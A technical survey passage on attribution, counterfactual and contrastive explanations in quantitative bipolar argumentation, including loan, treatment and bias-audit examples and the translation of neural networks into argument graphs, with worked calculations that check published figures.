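The attack by z has a positive score because it weakens an attacker of a's supporters. Yin and colleagues use this attack to show that the sign of a relation's score need not match its type when several paths lead onward from it. But both paths here contain one further attack, so either path alone would also make the score positive. A stronger counterexample is a DF-QuAD graph in which a relation has a score of +0.0458, yet removing it raises the topic argument's strength from 0.384 to 0.4. Raising the base score of the relation's source argument from 0.4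 to 0.7 changes the relation's score to −0.0283.

If only one path leads from a relation to the topic argument, neither problem can occur under any semantics with the usual monotonicity, including QE. Adding the relation to a coalition then either leaves the topic argument's strength unchanged or always moves it in the same direction, so the average effect has that direction too.

Their film example shows that a single score per argument can hide the different effects of its relations. A review with base score 0.9 praises an actor and a director and criticises the film's genre. The actor supports the film's rating, the director attacks the claim that the directing is bad, and the genre supports the rating. The rating has a base score of 0.5, and the remaining arguments have base scores of 0.1. Under DF-QuAD the rating ends at 0.951, and deleting the review would lower it to 0.55, so the review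 has a removal contribution of +0.401. The scores for its three relations are 0.198 for supporting the actor, 0.0135 for supporting the director and −0.0119 for attacking the genre. Someone who wanted to raise the rating further could dispute just the criticism of the genre, since removing that attack would take the rating to 0.955. They could not find this option from the review's score of +0.401 alone.

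Another of their examples, however, shows that adding up the scores along a path is a mistake. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for arguments about whether children easily learn a foreign language well. One argument, that children lack cognitive maturity, attacks the claim directly and also attacks a supporting argument about children immersed in the language from an early age. Yin and colleagues add the scores along the indirect path, get 0.0884, and conclude that this path makes a positive contribution. But the maturity argument weakens the claim by both routes. Its attack on the supporting argument has a score of about −0.006 under QE, and the sum is positive only because it also includes the supporting argument's own effect on the claim, about 0.094.

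Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic had already applied Shapley values to relations in 2017, in graphs that contain only attacks. As Yin and colleagues describe it, their method divides an argument's loss of strength among the attacks that hit it directly. A similar method applied to the graph with five relations would give each support for a about 0.152 and each of the three attacks zero. These scores correctly show which relations act on a, given the strengths of b and c. They do not show that z's attack on d also affects a, which is the reason for scoring every relation.

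### Estimating the scores by sampling

Exact scores for relations take as much computation as exact Shapley contributions for arguments, so Yin and colleagues estimate them. For each relation, their algorithm draws a random set of the other relations, records how much adding the relation changes the topic argument's strength, repeats this a chosen number of times and averages the results. (The printed version counts the number of samples down to 0 and then divides by it, an obvious slip.) If the algorithm draws these sets with the Shapley weights, the average approaches the exact score.

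They tested convergence on random graphs of up to 60 arguments and 1,760 relations, and report that the estimates typically settle within a few hundred samples. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the test measures how far an estimate moves every ten samples, and a running average moves less as samples accumulate whether or not it is approaching the right value.

The fraud-detection graph from earlier sections shows that the difference matters. It has 47 relations, and Yin and colleagues took 1,000 samples for each. Part of the graph is simple enough to calculate exactly. Argument 3, the claim that the case is not fraud, has six supporters, which have no attackers or supporters of their own.

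| Relation | Exact Shapley score | Published estimate | Score if every coalition is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument 3's attack on the topic argument | −0.429 | −0.455 | −0.4555 |
| Each of the six supports for argument 3 | −0.0112 | −0.0132 to −0.0164 | −0.0148 |

The estimates match the last column, apart from random error. The Shapley formula makes every coalition size equally likely, whereas a program that includes each relation with probability one half mostly draws medium-sized coalitions. Its averages approach the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, whose scores do not generally sum to the total change. The 47 published scores sum to about −0.262, but the topic argument lost only 0.246. More samples would not remove this discrepancy. The largest scores would probably rank the same under the Shapley formula, but the published scores are not accurate shares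 of the loss.

### Sources and claims that support each other

*Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) uses a graph with cycles, so none of the single-path results applies to it. Truth discovery means judging sources and their claims together without knowing in advance which to trust. The example has eleven sources and six claims about the year, place and theme of an exhibition. A source and each of its claims support each other, and contradictory claims attack each other, giving 28 supports and 6 attacks. Sources start at 0.5 and claims at 0, and QE converges on this graph.

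The topic argument is the claim, made by sources 7 to 10, that the exhibition's theme is art. Source 7 has a removal contribution of 0.084, and the other three have 0.067 each. Source 7 contributes more because it also reports that the year was 1962, and the support for that claim makes the source more credible. The claim about the year therefore contributes 0.0066 to the claim about the theme. Yin and colleagues point out that readers could easily miss this connection.

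An argument's contribution doesn't equal the sum of the scores of its relations. They found this surprising, but it should be expected. Removing source 8's support for the claim lowers the claim's strength by 0.0667, and removing the claim's support for source 8 lowers it by 0.0150, for a sum of 0.0817. Deleting source 8 lowers it by 0.0667. Source 8 can affect the claim only by supporting it, so once that relation is removed, the claim's support for the source no longer matters. Adding the two scores therefore counts part of the same effect twice.

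Removal and Shapley scores differ most for the rival claim about the theme. With all other relations in place, the rival's strength is close to 0, so removing its attack on the topic argument changes that argument's strength by only about 0.000008. The attack's estimated Shapley score is −0.028 because it also reflects the attack's effect in smaller coalitions, many of which leave out the relations that keep the rival weak.

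The sampled figures have the same problem as those for the fraud graph. The scores for arguments sum to 1.064 and those for relations to about 1.06, although a claim that starts at 0 cannot gain more than 1. Sources 8, 9 and 10 occupy identical positions but get scores of 0.256, 0.259 and 0.258. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of scores close to 0 are unreliable and sensibly leave those scores out of their diagrams.

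### Groups of arguments

A user may also want to know what a group of arguments contributed, such as everything one participant said in a debate. Naudot and colleagues extend the measures for single arguments to sets. The removal measure deletes the whole set, and the cut-then-remove variant first cuts the relations that reach the set from outside. The Shapley version treats the set as one player and every other argument as a separate player. The gradient version takes the largest slope of any member, on the assumption that the user wants the most effective way to strengthen the topic argument.

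A set's contribution is not generally the sum of its members' contributions, and it can have the opposite sign to each of them. In the mirror graph, let e have a base score of 0 and two supporters, g and h, each with a base score of 0.6. Without either supporter, a has strength 0.1. With only one, e has strength 0.6 and a has 0.316. With both, e rises to 0.84 and a falls to 0.221. Deleting only g or only h therefore strengthens a, so each has a removal contribution of −0.095, but together they contribute +0.121. Naudot and colleagues give a graph for each of the five semantics in which two arguments behave this way. An explanation that listed g and h separately as harmful would lead a user to delete both, and a would lose more than half its strength.

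Shapley contributions of sets fail to add up for a different reason. Suppose three attackers of strength 0.5 reduce a topic argument from 0.5 to 0.0625 under DF-QuAD, a loss of 0.4375. When two of them are treated as a set, the calculation has two players, the set and the third attacker, and the set's contribution is −0.281. The third attacker's contribution is calculated with all three attackers as separate players and is −0.146. These sum to −0.427, less than the full loss, because they come from games with different players. If the user first fixes the grouping and computes both contributions in the same two-player game, the third attacker's contribution is −0.156 and the two add up to the full loss. Naudot and colleagues also define this version, which is better for comparing participants in a debate.

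The next table lists the semantics under which each measure meets their main requirements. Consistency means that if two sets both help, or both harm, their union does not do the opposite. Symmetry means that the direct attackers and supporters, taken as one set, contribute 0 when their strengths match exactly.

| Requirement | Removal | Cut, then remove | Shapley | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
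| Contribution existence | all five | all five | all five | QE, Euler-based |
| Adding up for every grouping | none | none | none | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Counterfactuality | all five | none | none | none |
| Consistency | none | none | none | all five |
| Symmetry | all five | none | none | QE |

Contribution existence is easier to meet for sets, because deleting everything that can reach the topic argument always restores its base score. This also covers the earlier example of exact cancellation under QE, where deleting any one of four arguments changed nothing. Adding up becomes harder to meet, since the contributions must now sum correctly however the user groups the arguments. If one suitable grouping is enough, every measure except the largest slope passes trivially when all the arguments are in a single group. The largest slope meets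 consistency only because it never measures a joint effect, as the maximum over two sets together is always the larger of their two maxima.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the measures with a peer review, scored under DF-QuAD. The recommendation to accept a paper has a base score of 0.5 and a final score of 0.495. Novelty and appropriateness support it, while impact and comparison with earlier work attack it. Novelty has a removal contribution of 0.120 and impact has one of −0.075. As a set they contribute 0.045, which is exactly the sum of the two, because they are on opposite sides and DF-QuAD subtracts attack from support when the base score is 0.5. For two arguments on the same side, the sum can be far off. Novelty and appropriateness contribute 0.120 each, but deleting both would lower the recommendation by 0.42.

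## Explanations by what would have to change, and by contrast

A rejected loan applicant may care less about what each argument contributed than about what would have to change for the application to succeed. They may also want to know why the bank's assessment has changed since last month, or why the bank preferred another applicant. Contributions to a single strength don't directly show any of this, so researchers have developed other kinds of explanation.

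### Reaching a desired strength

*CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) uses a small argument graph about a loan application. The topic argument, that the bank should approve the loan, has a base score of 0.5. A high salary (base score 0.3) supports it, and a high risk of layoffs (0.7) attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks the topic argument, and a record of late payments (0.4) supports the credit argument. Under DF-QuAD, the topic argument has a final strength of 0.165, below the 0.5 needed for approval.

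The Shapley contributions are 0.0975 for salary, −0.34 for credit, −0.0525 for layoffs and −0.04 for late payments. (The paper swaps the last two values.) They add up to the loss of 0.335 and correctly single out the credit score, but they are little help to an applicant who wants the loan. No single change would be enough. Lowering the credit argument's base score to 0 raises the topic argument's final strength only to 0.345, because the late payments still lift the credit argument to 0.4. Raising the salary argument to 1 or lowering the layoffs argument to 0 gives 0.27. Even raising the topic argument's own base score to 1 gives only 0.33.

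Yin and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a new set of base scores that gives the topic argument a desired strength while the arguments and relations stay the same. They distinguish three versions of the problem. The strong version requires exactly the desired strength, the approximate version lets the result overshoot it by at most a small margin, and the weak version only requires the result to reach or cross it. The weak version is enough for a yes-or-no decision. New base scores are valid if they solve the chosen version, and a solution to a stricter version also solves the looser ones. The CE-QArg algorithm is designed for the approximate version because hitting an exact number is hard under non-linear rules.

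Validity alone is worth little. In any acyclic graph, under DF-QuAD or QE, one can give the topic argument the desired strength as its base score and set all the others to 0. Yin and colleagues call this the trivial counterfactual. For the loan, it amounts to the remark that the bank would approve if it knew nothing about the applicant. They therefore also want the new base scores $\tau'$ to be close to the old ones, and measure the distance as

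$$d_p(\tau,\tau') = \Bigl(\sum_{x} |\tau(x)-\tau'(x)|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the total change. With $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance, which penalises one large change more than several small ones. The table compares four valid answers for the loan, calculated from the DF-QuAD formulas.

| Base scores | Approval | Salary | Layoffs | Credit | Late payments | $d_1$ | $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
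| Present | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Trivial counterfactual | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Smallest $d_1$, approval fixed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Smallest $d_2$, approval fixed | 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.211 | 0.070 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Smallest $d_1$, approval free | 0.838 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

An applicant given the second answer would work only on their credit record, while one given the third would also look for a safer, better-paid job. Each answer is the closest by a reasonable standard. The last row is closer still, but only because the bank would start out in favour of approval, and that does not explain why it refused.

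Finding the closest solution is difficult in general, since a graph with cycles may have no closed formula for the final strength. CE-QArg therefore adjusts the base scores step by step. One part of the algorithm, polarity, decides whether each base score should go up or down, using the earlier rule about even and odd numbers of attacks on each path. In the loan graph, salary should go up and the other three should go down. If an argument has paths of both kinds, its polarity is unknown. Another part, priority, decides how far each base score moves. Yin and colleagues report that the algorithm was effective, scalable and robust on randomly generated graphs. Such graphs are a fair test of whether the search reaches its target, but they contain no applicants whose circumstances limit what can change.

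### When only some arguments may change

In the strength change explanations of Kampik and colleagues (2026), the user chooses which arguments are mutable, meaning that their base scores may change, and states the desired order of some options. An explanation is a set of changes to the base scores of mutable arguments that produces this order. It is optimal if no other explanation has a smaller total change.

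If some arguments are fixed, there may be no solution. Kampik and colleagues prove this for two cases. In the first, two options are in the wrong order and no mutable argument has a path to either. In the second, the two options have the same attackers and supporters, and neither option's own base score may change. Changes elsewhere in the graph then affect both options, and under DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based rule the option with the higher base score can never end up weaker than the other. An applicant in this position needs to know that nothing they do will help, and a list of contributions would not show this.

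In other cases a program has to search. Their program adds up the amounts by which options are in the wrong order, then uses gradients to adjust the mutable base scores until this total reaches 0. They tested it under DF-QuAD on layered graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, with 100 graphs for each of four layouts. It almost always succeeded when every argument was mutable, but that task always has an easy solution, which is to set the other arguments' base scores to 0 and put the options' base scores in the desired order.

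The search succeeded less often when only the middle layers could be changed, and least often when only the first layer could. In many applications the first layer holds the facts about a person or a case, so the most useful answers would involve changes to that layer, where the search is least reliable. A failure is also hard to interpret, since there may be no solution, or the program may have stopped too early or become stuck in a local minimum.

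### Why a ranking changed

People also ask for explanations when new information has changed a conclusion. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) compares a graph with its updated version. Two topic arguments are strength-inconsistent if the update changes their order by strength, including when a lead becomes a tie. An explanation is a set of arguments that the update added or removed, or whose base scores or outgoing relations it changed.

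- A set is a sufficient explanation if making only its changes, and none of the others, already alters the order.
- It is a counterfactual explanation if it is sufficient and undoing its changes, while keeping all the others, restores the original order.
- It is a necessary explanation if it is sufficient, shares at least one argument with every sufficient set, and has no smaller subset that does the same.

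The main example uses a rule that adds the strengths of supporters to the base score and subtracts those of attackers, without keeping the result between 0 and 1. A trader compares buying, b (base score 1), with selling, c (base score 5). Argument a, a market condition (base score 1), supports b and attacks c. This gives b a strength of 2 and c a strength of 4, so the trader sells. The update raises a's base score to 2 and adds arguments d (base score 1), which attacks a and supports e, and e (base score 3), which attacks c. Now b has a strength of 2 and c has a strength of 0, so the trader buys.

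| Changes made | Strength of b | Strength of c | Has the order changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 | no |
| a | 3 | 3 | yes, a tie |
| d | 1 | 5 | no |
| e | 2 | 1 | yes |
| a and d | 2 | 4 | no |
| a and e | 3 | 0 | yes |
| d and e | 1 | 1 | yes, a tie |
| a, d and e | 2 | 0 | yes |

The smallest sufficient explanations are {a} and {e}. Only {e} is also counterfactual. If the change to e is undone, only the changes to a and d remain and c leads again, whereas undoing the change to a leaves a tie. The necessary explanation is {a, e}, because every set that alters the order contains a or e, but neither is in all such sets.

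It is odd that argument a counts as an explanation here, because in the full update d cancels the rise in a's base score, so a ends at 1, as before. a is sufficient only when d is left out, and then only because a tie counts as a change. Kampik and colleagues suggest a variant for Dung's frameworks in which only a real reversal counts. Applying it to this example reduces all three kinds of explanation to {e}, which seems the right answer to why the trader is now buying.

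"Necessary" also needs to be read carefully, because it doesn't have its ordinary meaning here. In another of their examples, an update adds two supporters to one option and an attacker to its rival. The attacker together with either supporter is enough to reverse the order of the two options. The attacker is in every sufficient set, but it is not a necessary explanation by itself because it is not sufficient alone. The necessary explanations are the two sets that pair the attacker with one supporter, even though neither supporter is needed in the ordinary sense.

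Kampik and colleagues prove that a non-empty explanation of each kind exists exactly when the order has changed. Their method can also explain why a single topic argument has crossed a threshold, by adding an unconnected argument whose base score equals the threshold and asking why their order changed.

The number of sets to check can double with every changed argument, so the program by Kampik and colleagues leaves out unchanged arguments and those with no path to either option, and tries small sets first. In tests under QE with up to 100 arguments, where updates affected about a fifth of them, the slowest case took around 12.5 seconds. That is fast enough for a human debate, though they expect larger or denser graphs to need better methods.

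### Why this option and not that one

Often nothing has been updated, and the user wonders why one option ranks above another. Yin and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?", where Q is some alternative that did not happen. They trace this claim to the philosopher Peter Lipton and the AI researcher Tim Miller, among others. A good answer identifies what separates P from Q, which Lipton called a difference condition, and can leave out whatever they share. Miller adds that such answers are simpler and easier to follow. A system that gives contrastive explanations still has to ask or guess which alternative a particular person has in mind.

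Suppose a graph classifies an animal as a zebra, a horse or a tiger from two features, having stripes and eating plants. Both features support zebra. Eating plants supports horse and attacks tiger, while having stripes supports tiger and attacks horse. With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives zebra 0.875 and the other two 0.5 each. An explanation of why the animal is a zebra should mention its stripes if the alternative is a horse, and that it eats plants if the alternative is a tiger.

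Yin and colleagues obtain such answers by subtraction. If $\phi_p(x)$ is the contribution of argument $x$ to option $p$, by removal, Shapley or gradient, then its contrastive contribution to $p$ over $q$ is

$$\Phi_{p \succeq q}(x) = \phi_p(x) - \phi_q(x).$$

A positive number means that $x$ did more for $p$ than for $q$. Subtraction may look like just one choice among many, but they show that three requirements single it out. Antisymmetry requires the sign to flip when the options change places. Calibration requires that if $x$ contributes nothing to $q$, its contrastive contribution equal its contribution to $p$. Additivity requires that for any third option $r$,

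$$\Phi_{p \succeq q}(x) = \Phi_{p \succeq r}(x) + \Phi_{r \succeq q}(x).$$

The proof adds to the graph an argument $r$ that has no relations. Nothing contributes to $r$, so the first term on the right is $\phi_p(x)$ by calibration, and the second is $-\phi_q(x)$ by antisymmetry and calibration. The result covers every contrastive measure that depends only on the two individual contributions, provided that adding an unconnected argument does not change them.

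Additivity rules out most of the alternative formulas. For example, $(\phi_p-\phi_q)(1+\phi_p^2\phi_q^2)$ satisfies antisymmetry and calibration but not additivity. The requirement is reasonable when a user compares several options, because without it the answers for zebra over horse and horse over tiger might not add up to the answer for zebra over tiger. It also saves computation. With 30 options there are 435 pairs, but a program needs to calculate only 29 contrasts directly and can get the rest by addition.

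Because the formula is a subtraction, a contrastive explanation adds no information to the two individual explanations, but it saves the reader from comparing two lists. The next table applies the formula to zebra over horse.

| Measure | Stripes | Eats plants | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| Shapley | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.375 |
| Gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

All three measures pick out the stripes. Eating plants supports both animals, but the measures give it a negative contribution rather than 0. This is because the stripes already support zebra, so a second supporter adds less to zebra than a lone supporter adds to horse.

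### The three measures still disagree

Because zebra and horse started from the same base score, the Shapley contrasts add up to zebra's lead of 0.375. The other contrasts in the table do not. If the options affect each other, as rival treatments may, the sum needs a correction for what each option contributed to the other. For the lead, as for single strengths, only removal guarantees counterfactuality and only the gradient guarantees local faithfulness.

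Yin and colleagues show this with two graphs, each containing options p and q and two other arguments, x and y. In both graphs, all base scores are 0.5, the rule is DF-QuAD, and q attacks p.

| Other relations in the graph | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x attacks y and q; y supports p and attacks q | −0.031 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x supports y and attacks p and q; y attacks q | 0.047 | 0.036 | −0.156 |

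The numbers are x's contributions to p minus its contributions to q. In the first graph, deleting x would widen p's lead over q from 0.344 to 0.375, yet the Shapley and gradient contrasts are positive, which indicates that x helps p. In the second, a small increase in x's base score would narrow the lead, although the removal and Shapley contrasts are positive. Subtracting contributions therefore does not resolve the earlier conflict between the measures.

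### A treatment and a biased classifier

A medical example from the same paper shows how much the choice between an individual and a contrastive explanation can matter. The example is simplified and has not been clinically validated. Its graph connects five symptoms or test results to three diagnoses, and the diagnoses to three treatments that attack one another. Under QE, with all base scores at 0.5, the final strengths are 0.356 for antiviral therapy, 0.237 for antibiotic therapy and 0.148 for bronchodilator therapy.

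The recommended treatment has therefore lost strength, and its Shapley contributions sum to −0.144. If a patient asked why the system recommends antivirals, these contributions would explain why the antiviral score fell. The contrast with antibiotics instead explains why antivirals lead by 0.12. Among the symptoms and tests, a positive PCR test (which detects a pathogen's genetic material) favours antivirals most. An elevated white blood cell count has little influence on the antiviral score but has the most negative contrast, because it strongly supports antibiotics. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrast is close to zero.

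The biased classifier described earlier, which rated defendants' risk of reoffending, provides a larger test. Before training it, Yin and colleagues relabelled 70 per cent of the low-risk African-American defendants as medium risk, and about 70 per cent of the medium-risk ones as high. They then examined 141 defendants whom the network rated as medium risk, matching their labels, but rated as low risk when only their race was changed. Among the eight inputs, race ranked 5.16 in importance on average in the gradient explanation of "medium", and 2.62 in the contrast between "medium" and "low".

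This is a clear improvement, but the test made it easy to achieve because Yin and colleagues already knew which contrast would reveal the bias. They had selected these 141 defendants because changing their race changed their rating from medium to low. An auditor without that knowledge would have to try several contrasts, or could simply change each defendant's race and rerun the network, as Yin and colleagues did to select the cases.

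### Contesting a result through its weights

A person may accept every argument in a graph but think the system gives some of them too much weight. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack and support a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength it passes on. A weight of 1 leaves the usual computation unchanged, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the relation. ARGORA, a system for language models covered later, relies on such deletions. Contesting a result means finding weights that give the topic argument the strength a user thinks is right.

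They argue that in a film recommender, changing the weights is better than changing the base scores, because the base scores come from reviews, while the weights represent how much a particular user cares about acting, themes or writing. Weights also allow finer control. For example, Ben Affleck both acted in and co-wrote *The Town*, and a user who admires only his acting can change the weight of one relation without changing the other.

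Changing the weights cannot produce every strength. The topic argument is strongest when all supports have weight 1 and all attacks have weight 0. It is weakest when the supports for it have weight 0, the attacks on it have weight 1, and its attackers are as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that, under the rules they consider, every strength between these limits can be reached in an acyclic graph. Their algorithm finds suitable weights by calculating how sensitive the strength is to each weight and adjusting all the weights in small steps.

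The algorithm reached its target on every random graph tested, including dense ones with up to 904 relations, although it sometimes had to restart from different weights. In the tests on recommender-like graphs, the target was halfway between the two limits, so a solution always existed. The result is good evidence that the search works, but real users may ask for a target that can't be reached.

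This happens in their own film example, where no choice of weights can bring the film's rating of 0.827 near the 0.3 that the user wants. The rule, modelled on neural networks, adds the weighted strengths of supporters to the log-odds of the base score and subtracts those of attackers. The supporters, acting and themes, have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.121, and the one attacker, writing, has a strength of 0.02. Ignoring both supporters and giving the attack full weight would lower the log-odds from 1.56 to no less than 1.25, a rating of about 0.78. A user who dislikes the film that much would have to dispute the base scores or add an argument that the graph lacks.

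### Could a person make the change, or accept it as a reason?

A valid counterfactual guarantees only that the new numbers produce the desired result. In the loan graph, one solution lowers the base score for late payments from 0.4 to 0.046. If the bank recorded the payments wrongly, the applicant can ask for a correction today. If the record is right, the applicant can only wait for the late payments to matter less. The distance is the same in both cases. A rise of 0.1 in the salary argument also counts the same as a fall of 0.1 in the layoffs argument, although an applicant may control neither. To turn such numbers into advice, a designer must know how the base scores depend on facts about the person and how hard each fact is to change.

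The smallest change that would produce a desired strength can still be a poor explanation. In the conflict graph from the discussion of requirements, e supports two attackers and one supporter of the topic argument. When e has a base score of 0.7, the topic argument has a final strength of 0.395. Bringing it back to 0.5 without changing its own base score could be done by lowering e's base score to 0, a change of 0.7, or by raising it to 1, a change of 0.3. No smaller change would work. If e were an allegation against a defendant and the topic argument were their innocence, the closest counterfactual would be that they would look more innocent if the allegation were certain. This is true of the computation, but no defendant would accept it as an explanation, and a court should not either.

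Conversely, some inputs that nobody can change are important reasons for a result. A defendant cannot change race, so a search for practical advice should treat race as fixed. But if a different race would have lowered the risk rating, the defendant needs to know that to challenge the rating. A system that limits every explanation to arguments the person can change would hide this discrimination. It is therefore better to run one search over the inputs the person can change, to find advice, and another over all the inputs, to find grounds for complaint.

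Who may change a number also depends on what it represents. Film viewers are the best judges of how much they care about acting, so they can reasonably set that weight. Loan applicants don't have that authority over how much late payments should count. They can argue that the bank's weight is unfair, but the algorithm can only compute the effect of a different weight, not establish that it is right.

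## Trained models redescribed as argument graphs

If a bank uses an argument graph to compute its decision, an applicant who knows which base scores to change knows how to change the decision. But many decisions come from a trained model, and the graph is derived from that model afterwards. An explanation based on the graph then helps the applicant only if it also holds for the model.

### How much of the model the graph covers

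In the intrinsic case described earlier, the system reasons with the graph, so the graph cannot misrepresent it. For graphs extracted from a model afterwards, Čyras and colleagues call an explanation complete if the graph represents the whole model and approximate if it represents only part of it.

A complete explanation needs a proof that the graph and the model correspond. Čyras and colleagues describe such a correspondence for scheduling, in which each argument assigns a job to a machine and attacks represent constraints. In their example of an inefficient schedule, one machine has jobs 1 and 2 and the other has job 3. The matching set of arguments contains an attack, which shows that swapping jobs 2 and 3 would help. This advice holds for the real schedule because schedules and sets of arguments correspond one to one.

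An approximate explanation requires a measure of how far it departs from the model, and the result depends on whether one compares only the outputs or also the steps that lead to them. Čyras and colleagues admit that their classification "is not crisp". The classification applies to individual translations rather than types of model, since neural networks have both complete and approximate translations.

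### A neural network as an argument graph

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives a complete translation of the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training, sums the results, and adds a constant called its bias. It then applies an activation function, here the logistic function $\varphi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

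| Neural network | Argument graph |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support with that weight |
| Negative weight | Attack with that weight |
| Bias $\theta$ | Base score $\varphi(\theta)$ |
| Input value, from 0 to 1 | Base score of an argument with no attackers or supporters |
| Output of a neuron | Final strength |

The gradual semantics is

$$\sigma(a) = \varphi\Bigl(\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{1-\tau(a)} + \sum_{b} w(b,a)\,\sigma(b)\Bigr),$$

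where the sum runs over the attackers and supporters of $a$, and $w(b,a)$ is negative for an attack. The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias. The film-rating example in the previous section used the same rule, but with weights limited to sizes from 0 to 1.

An example network has inputs x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, a hidden neuron h and an output neuron o. Neuron h has a bias of −1 and weights of 3 from x and −2 from y, so its output is $\varphi(-1 + 2.4 - 0.4) = \varphi(1) = 0.731$. Neuron o has a bias of 0.5 and a weight of −2 from h, so its output is $\varphi(0.5 - 1.462) = 0.276$.

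In the graph, x supports h, y attacks h, and h attacks o. The base scores are 0.269 for h and 0.622 for o, which have log-odds of −1 and 0.5, so the calculation is the same and the final strengths are again 0.731 and 0.276. Potyka shows that this holds for every network of this type. A multilayer perceptron has no cycles, so computing the strengths in topological order is the same as running the network.

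The methods from earlier sections therefore also apply to the network. Deleting h from the graph raises o to 0.622, so h's removal contribution is −0.346. Fixing the neuron's output at 0 has exactly the same effect in the network.

### Exact but unreadable

This translation leaves out what the arguments mean. In the debate about ventilation, one argument was that elderly occupants need simple settings, whereas neuron h has only a number and some connections. Potyka concedes that the networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output becomes a graph of 231 arguments and 13,100 relations, with 10,000 paths from each input to the output. Potyka sees more promise in starting from a small argument graph whose contents people know, then learning its base scores and weights from data as if it were a network.

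When arguments have no content, a reader learns little even from the words "attack" and "support". Suppose another network replaces h with a neuron h′ that has a bias of 1 and weights of −3 from x and 2 from y. The output of h′ is always 1 minus that of h. If o in this network has a bias of −1.5 and a weight of 2 from h′, the two networks give the same output for every input.

| | Network with h | Network with h′ |
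|---|---|---|
| Base score of o | 0.622 | 0.182 |
| Hidden neuron's relation to o | attack | support |
| Final strength of o | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Removal contribution of the hidden neuron | −0.346 | +0.094 |
| Removal contribution of x | −0.250 | −0.250 |

Each graph is faithful to its own network, and training could produce either network. In one graph, an attacker weakens a conclusion that was initially likely, while in the other, a supporter strengthens a conclusion that was initially unlikely. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, raise a related doubt about base scores, which are supposed to give an argument's strength in advance, whereas a network starts training from random weights. The contribution of x is the same in both networks, so a reader can interpret it without knowing what the hidden neuron represents.

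Deleting a hidden neuron can also put the network in a state that its training didn't cover, a problem that argument graphs written by people don't have. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful attributions: the attributions must predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the states that those interventions produce. Potyka's graph can meet the first condition because it predicts the effect of every deletion exactly. It usually fails the second because most training never runs the network with a particular neuron missing. The figure of −0.346 is correct for the network without h, but it may be a poor guide to what h does when the network runs normally.

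### Merging neurons into fewer arguments

Researchers have tried to make such graphs readable by using fewer arguments and showing what each one represents. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) select neurons or groups of neurons, such as the filters in one layer of an image classifier, and pair each with a representation that people can interpret. They take the argument strengths from an existing method that traces a prediction back through the network, and require them to behave as they would in a debate. For example, strong attacks must lower an argument's strength.

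*SpArX* (2023), by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, observes that an explanation can fit a network's inputs and outputs without being faithful to its mechanics. The SpArX method merges each group of hidden neurons with similar outputs into one neuron, averaging their biases and incoming weights and adding up their outgoing weights. Potyka's translation then turns the smaller network into a graph that matches it exactly, so any mismatch with the original network comes from the merging.

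Two measures, which Kim and Lee restate, capture this mismatch. Input-output unfaithfulness compares the outputs of the original network $M$ and the merged network $\mu$ over a dataset $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{x \in \Delta}\ \sum_{v\ \text{output}} \bigl(O^{M}_x(v) - O^{\mu}_x(v)\bigr)^2.$$

Structural unfaithfulness compares each hidden neuron with the merged neuron $C(v)$ that replaced it:

$$\sum_{x \in \Delta}\ \sum_{v\ \text{hidden}} \bigl(O^{M}_x(v) - O^{\mu}_x(C(v))\bigr)^2.$$

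For an explanation of a single case, local versions give more weight to similar cases.

A contrived network shows why both measures are necessary. One input, x, feeds four hidden neurons with weights of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and biases of 0. Each hidden neuron supports the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a bias of −2. The next table gives the results for x = 1 as hidden neurons are merged. The first step merges the two neurons that x supports, the second merges the two that x attacks, and the third merges all the hidden neurons into one.

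| Hidden arguments left | Output | Input-output unfaithfulness | Structural unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.00003 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.397 |

With one hidden argument left, the output is exactly right for every value of x, because the effects of x on the original neurons cancel out. But the incoming weights average 0, so x has no influence on the merged argument, although it influences all four neurons in the original network. When the graph shrank from three hidden arguments to two, the output error fell while the structural error doubled.

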